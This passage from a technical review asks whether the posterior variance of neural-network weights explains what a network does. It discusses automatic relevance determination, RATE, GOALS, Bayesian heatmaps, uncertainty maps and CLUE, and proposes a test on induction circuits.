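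The researchers therefore changed one component at a time, measured each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, and kept only draws that preserved the predictions. They did this for all 144 components at 154 points in training and compared the results with a circuit for matching brackets, which they had identified separately by intervening on the model. As training progressed, a component's total curvature tended to change along with the effect of removing it. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for other variables, but most of it came from a trend common to the whole model. An estimate of the number of constrained directions was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

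## Whether weight uncertainty explains what a network does

Ji and colleagues could check their curvature estimates against a circuit they had found by other means. A claim that a weight's variance explains a network's behaviour needs a similar check, but it first needs a standard for what counts as an explanation. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) adopts a common definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...".

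### Three tests for an explanation

To count as an explanation in this sense, a weight's posterior variance should pass three tests:

- Stability: networks trained on the same data from different random starts should lead to the same reading.
- Prediction: the variance should predict what happens when someone changes or removes a component, and do so better than the component's size or gradient.
- Understanding: a person who knows the variance should learn something about what the network computes.

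The exact variances in the three-feature model are stable, because every correct calculation gives 1/99, 1/3 and 1. They only partly pass the prediction test, because the effect of deleting a weight depends on its mean as well as its variance. The main difficulty is using them to understand what the model does. A person can calculate how many training examples had a feature on by taking one over its weight's variance and subtracting one. But reversing the sign of every training output would make the model compute the opposite function without changing the variances.

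In a network with hidden neurons, the training outputs do affect the variances, because the curvature depends on the trained weights. Stability is also harder to test in such a network, because researchers must match and rescale the hidden units before comparing two networks. The main evidence on prediction comes from pruning experiments, and it is mixed. The signal-to-noise ratio clearly beat magnitude in Turishcheva's vision transformers, but it did no better than the size of the mean in Kuhn's networks.

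### Automatic relevance determination

Automatic relevance determination (ARD), an early method that MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, uses the prior variance of the weights, not the posterior variance, to indicate which inputs are relevant. All the weights leaving one input share a prior variance, which is estimated from the data during training. This variance shrinks towards zero if the input does not help to predict the output, which holds its weights near zero, while a useful input gets a larger variance that allows larger weights.

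MacKay's version picks the prior variances that make the training outputs most probable, averaged over the weights. Neal's version samples the prior variances along with the weights. In the three-feature model, each input has only one weight, so MacKay's version has a simple solution. If n examples have the feature on and their average output is ȳ, the best prior variance is

ȳ² − 1/n

or zero if this is negative. Noise alone gives the average output a variance of 1/n, so the formula keeps only the part of ȳ² that noise does not account for.

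| Feature | Examples | Average output | Learned prior variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | 3 | 8.99 | 0.010 |
| First, if it had almost no effect | 98 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 8.50 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0 | None | Undetermined | Same as the prior variance |

With a fixed prior, the weight of the first feature has a posterior variance of 1/99 whether or not the feature has an effect. ARD distinguishes these cases because its learned prior variance depends on the outputs. Even with ARD, a low posterior variance is not a reliable sign of importance, since the useless feature has the lowest. For the third feature, every prior variance fits the data equally well, so ARD cannot determine whether the feature is relevant.

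ARD finds a relevant input when its effect stands out from the noise. The threshold is so low that a feature with no effect exceeds it by chance about 32% of the time, though its learned variance is then usually small. Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. If two features are always on together, the data determine only the sum of their prior variances. One training run may keep both features while another drops one, so their separate relevance is not stable. Inputs also need a common scale before anyone compares their learned variances, because converting an input from metres to centimetres divides its variance by 10,000.

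Neal found the Bayesian approach effective at identifying relevant inputs, and MacKay won a prediction competition by a significant margin using automatic relevance determination (ARD). In a demonstration program by Nabney, a small network learns a sine wave that depends on one of its three inputs. The documentation describes the second input as a noisier copy of the first and the third as irrelevant. The learned values reflect the inputs' relative importance. *Automatic Relevance Determination (ARD)* presents a related scheme for networks with random weights, which also detected irrelevant inputs and effectively switched them off.

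In a doctoral thesis on interpretable models, Kandola cites Gibbs's observation that the easiest way to make a model interpretable is to use parameters with clear meanings. ARD does this at the input layer, where each prior variance belongs to a named quantity such as temperature, but a weight between two hidden layers is not tied to any named quantity.

### From weight posteriors to important inputs

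RATE, short for "relative centrality", also ranks inputs, but it uses the posterior of a trained model. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues adapted it to networks in which only the output weights have distributions:

1. Train the earlier layers with ordinary fixed weights and fit a mean-field Gaussian to the output weights.
2. Calculate the distribution of the network's outputs on the training examples.
3. For each input, calculate the covariance between its values and the outputs across the examples. This is the input's effect, and it has a distribution because the outputs do.
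4. Set one effect to zero and use the KL divergence to measure how much this changes the distribution of all the other effects. Each input's score is its share of the total.

If μ is the posterior mean of an effect, its score before step 4 converts it to a share is approximately

½ μ² (1/conditional variance − 1/marginal variance)

where both variances are those of the effect, not of a weight. The two terms have the same form as the two pruning costs. One is the cost of deleting the effect while the others stay fixed, and the other is the cost once they have adjusted. RATE thus measures how far the other effects can compensate for a missing one.

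For example, an effect with a mean of 2, a marginal variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with a single other effect has a score of about 8.5. Without the correlation, the score is zero, however large the effect is. Under this formula, RATE can identify an important input only if its effect has some correlation with another, although Ish-Horowicz and colleagues state that RATE will still identify an important input that has no significant relationships with others.

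They first tested RATE on simulated data with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the output. Half of the explained variation came from pairs of inputs acting together. They compared RATE with a random forest and gradient boosting, two models built from decision trees, which they trained to imitate the network. The table shows the median probability that each method ranked a relevant input above an irrelevant one.

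| Task | Examples | RATE | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical prediction | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Classification | 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Classification | 30,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

RATE took about a hundredth of the computing time of gradient boosting. But the comparison did not include a ranking by the mean effect alone, so it does not show whether the posterior variances helped.

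On real data, the researchers shuffled input values between test examples, starting with the inputs ranked most important. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. When a network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones, rankings based on gradients did best and RATE was in the middle. RATE was among the best three methods for telling odd digits from even ones, but so was the plain gradient. RATE therefore did not beat the gradient consistently, which it would have to do to pass the prediction test.

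For film reviews, the words that RATE ranked highest were mostly negative, and shuffling them lowered accuracy much more than shuffling those ranked highest by a random forest. A version of RATE for groups of inputs identified 49 mouse genes related to body mass index, compared with 33 for a random forest. Some of these genes had known links to the trait. But the cut-off was the average score of all 3,749 genes, so a longer list is not necessarily more accurate.

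*A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression* (Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford, 2023) criticises RATE for always making some inputs look more important than others, even when the data are pure noise. Its alternative, GOALS ("global and local score"), adds a fixed amount to one input and measures how much the model's output changes for each example. These changes are the local scores, and their average is the global score.

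Winn-Nuñez and colleagues demonstrated GOALS on Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models with a distribution over functions instead of network weights. In simulations with 25 inputs, GOALS was better than RATE at finding inputs that mattered only in combination with others, but it made slightly more false discoveries. With 5,747 real genetic markers and simulated traits, GOALS beat five common methods and was competitive with RATE. For 500 inputs and 1,000 examples, GOALS took one second and RATE took 60.

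They also applied both methods to 1,814 mice with 10,227 genetic markers. For levels of high-density lipoprotein, which carries cholesterol, RATE's ten highest-ranked markers were mainly in two genes. The top ten from GOALS covered 13 relevant genes on five chromosomes. The local scores of some markers also differed greatly between mice in different cages.

GOALS calculates its scores from the posterior mean and does not use the variance. In the three-feature model, turning on the third feature changes the mean output by zero. If the first feature had no effect, turning it on would also change the mean output by about zero. The two features would then have about the same score, but the posterior standard deviation would be 1 for the third and 0.1 for the first. Only the variance distinguishes a feature that never appeared in the data from one that did and had no effect. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues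 suggest using these variances to set a threshold for significance.

### Distributions of heatmaps

Many methods explain an image classifier's output with a heatmap, which gives each pixel a relevance score for the chosen class. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) extended one of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, to Bayesian networks. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, generalised the approach to any heatmap method. They draw many weight settings from an approximate posterior, make a heatmap with each, and combine the results pixel by pixel:

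- The average map shows the mean relevance. For several common methods, it equals the heatmap of the network's average prediction.
- The intersection map shows the 5th percentile, so a pixel scores highly only if 95% of the maps give it at least that much relevance.
- The union map shows the 95th percentile, so a pixel can score highly even if only a few maps highlight it.
- A combined map, called UAI+, shows how consistently each pixel's relevance exceeds a small threshold.

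On an ImageNet photograph of a cat, the intersection map highlighted only the eyes and nose. The union map covered nearly the whole cat, including whiskers that the average map missed. Clustering the maps for a picture of trousers produced seven patterns, which Bykov and colleagues interpret as different prediction strategies.

The researchers tested whether the heatmaps highlight the right region by pasting handwritten digits onto random photographs. They used 10,000 test images and 100 heatmaps for each. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a digit pixel has higher relevance than a background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. The share is the fraction of all positive relevance that falls on the digit. "Dropout" means drawing weight settings by randomly switching off units.

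| Map | Ranking, Laplace | Share, Laplace | Ranking, dropout | Share, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.535 | 84.6% | 0.535 | 91.8% |
| Average | 0.503 | 85.1% | 0.512 | 91.4% |
| Intersection | 0.149 | 78.3% | 0.170 | 98.8% |
| Union | 0.863 | 70.0% | 0.858 | 87.0% |
| UAI+ | 0.783 | 79.4% | 0.714 | 93.7% |

Averaging over the posterior gave almost the same result as using fixed weights. The union map ranked pixels far better, and the intersection map ranked them far worse than chance. If a pixel's relevance is roughly Gaussian, its 95th percentile is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations and its 5th percentile is the mean minus the same amount. The means rank the pixels at about chance level, so the digit stands out mainly because relevance varies more there than in the background.

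This is some of the best evidence that weight uncertainty can add to an explanation, but the benefit may not require a correct posterior. An ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, which has no variance for any single weight, gave a slightly better union ranking of 0.877. Bykov and colleagues also note that adding simple random noise to the weights can produce similar explanations. They did not test whether noise of the same size on every weight would locate the digit as well.

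The same approach helped with images of lung tissue. The researchers trained a classifier to detect cancer and compared its heatmaps with cells that pathologists had marked. The ranking score rose from 0.653 with fixed weights to 0.720 with the 99th percentile, although scores varied widely between images. The researchers suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low percentiles to find the areas most likely to be cancerous.

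Another test used a classifier that earlier researchers had found to recognise horses by a watermark on the photographs. The watermark remained visible in the intersection map, which means that almost all the sampled networks relied on it. A user can therefore use the map to tell a systematic flaw from an artefact of a single heatmap, though the earlier researchers found this flaw without a posterior.

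### Which inputs make a network uncertain

A heatmap can also show which parts of an image cause the network's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, Chai (2018) replaces a small patch of an image with plausible pixels and measures how the uncertainty changes. Repeating this across the image gives separate maps for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

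In hard images from CIFAR-10, the main object usually reduced aleatoric uncertainty, and the background often increased epistemic uncertainty. In one picture of a ship, the grey water made the network less certain, perhaps because most ships in the training data appear against a blue background. A fence also made the network less certain in a photograph of a horse that it misclassified as a deer.

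Chai checked this interpretation by training networks on 10% to 100% of the ship pictures. As the number of ships grew, epistemic uncertainty for a test ship fell, and the areas that had raised it faded from the map. Aleatoric uncertainty also fell, although more data should not remove noise, so the two maps do not cleanly separate lack of data from noise. Three networks trained from different random starts gave similar maps for an example image. This suggests that the maps are stable, but Chai judged the similarity by eye and describes the whole approach as "entirely qualitative".

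Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look instead for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the network confident. Changing pixels directly can lower the uncertainty without producing a realistic image. Their method, CLUE, therefore uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs it:

1. Compress the uncertain input into a code.
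2. Reconstruct an input from the code and measure the main network's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for the distance from the original input.
4. Adjust the code to reduce this total, and repeat for up to 35 steps.
5. Show the user how the final reconstruction differs from the original.

For an ambiguous handwritten digit, this might complete a missing stroke. The researchers compared CLUE with two other methods, one that followed the gradient of the uncertainty and one that replaced selected inputs. They used artificial data whose true uncertainty they could calculate. On a score that rewarded removing uncertainty while keeping the input realistic, CLUE came first on six of ten tasks and tied on another in the published figures, though the researchers report eight wins in the text.

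Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helped people. Each participant saw one input the network was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third. The examples came from data on law students and criminal defendants. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each version of the 18-question test.

| Source of the "certain" example | Correct answers |
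|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

The groups were small, but the gap is large, and the study directly tests whether people can use an explanation to predict a network's behaviour. Participants learned to predict the network's confidence, not its answers. CLUE works with any differentiable measure of uncertainty, and the researchers also ran it on ordinary networks, so it does not depend on a posterior over the weights.

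*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) points out that CLUE is slow and has no complete method for finding several different explanations of the same input. It proposes a search for a varied set of explanations near the original code, and a faster version of CLUE that summarises explanations for groups of inputs.

### Weight variances and known circuits

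RATE, Bykov's heatmaps, Chai's maps and CLUE all explain inputs or predictions. Those that use weight distributions do so to produce a distribution of outputs, and none assigns a meaning to the variance of a single weight. Baker's susceptibilities and Ji's curvature estimates come closer, because both studies compared posterior quantities with known circuits, but these measures describe whole components. None of these studies tested whether the variances of individual weights reveal a circuit, though other recent work may have.

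A direct test could use small language models with an induction circuit, which researchers can identify by switching off attention heads. Twenty models trained from different random starts would be enough to test stability. Heads can change places between models just as hidden units can, so the researchers would have to match them by function and put their weights on a common scale. They would estimate the variances with at least two methods, such as a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation and local sampling, and with two different priors. A pattern that appeared under only one method or prior would not be a property of the circuit.

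To test prediction, they would remove weights one at a time and measure the loss on repeated sequences, which the circuit handles, and on other text. They would then check whether the variance improves a forecast of these losses that already uses each weight's size and gradient. This control is essential because circuit weights may simply be larger than others. Dead weights would be a useful second control because Laplace and SWAG give them different variances.

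Testing whether weight variances help people understand a network would require human participants, as in the CLUE study. One group could see the variances of a model's weights and another only their sizes, and both would predict how the model responds to new text. If the first group did no better, the variances would not have helped them understand the computation, even if they helped an algorithm choose which weights to prune.

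### The case for and against

The best argument for treating weight variance as an explanation is that a network's fixed weights do not show which parts of its behaviour the data support. A weight of zero can mean that a feature has no effect or that it never appeared in the training data, and the variance distinguishes the two. The posterior can likewise separate a heatmap pattern that nearly all plausible networks share from one that depends on which network happened to be sampled. Someone deciding whether to trust a network in a new setting needs this information as much as a description of its calculations. The variance also has a precise meaning in data compression, where it indicates how coarsely a weight can be rounded.

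A critic can accept all this and still deny that a weight's variance explains the computation. The most direct objection is that rescaling a hidden unit changes the variances of its weights but not the network's function, and an explanation of what a network does should be the same for two networks that compute the same function.

A supporter could answer that the variance describes one trained network in one fixed coordinate system. This defence works when the variance reflects how much disturbing a weight harms the network's performance, which researchers can measure in the same coordinates. It fails for the exact posterior, where interchangeable hidden units give many weights identical marginal variances. Bykov's maps and CLUE avoid the problem because they use the posterior only through the network's outputs, which do not change when hidden units swap places.
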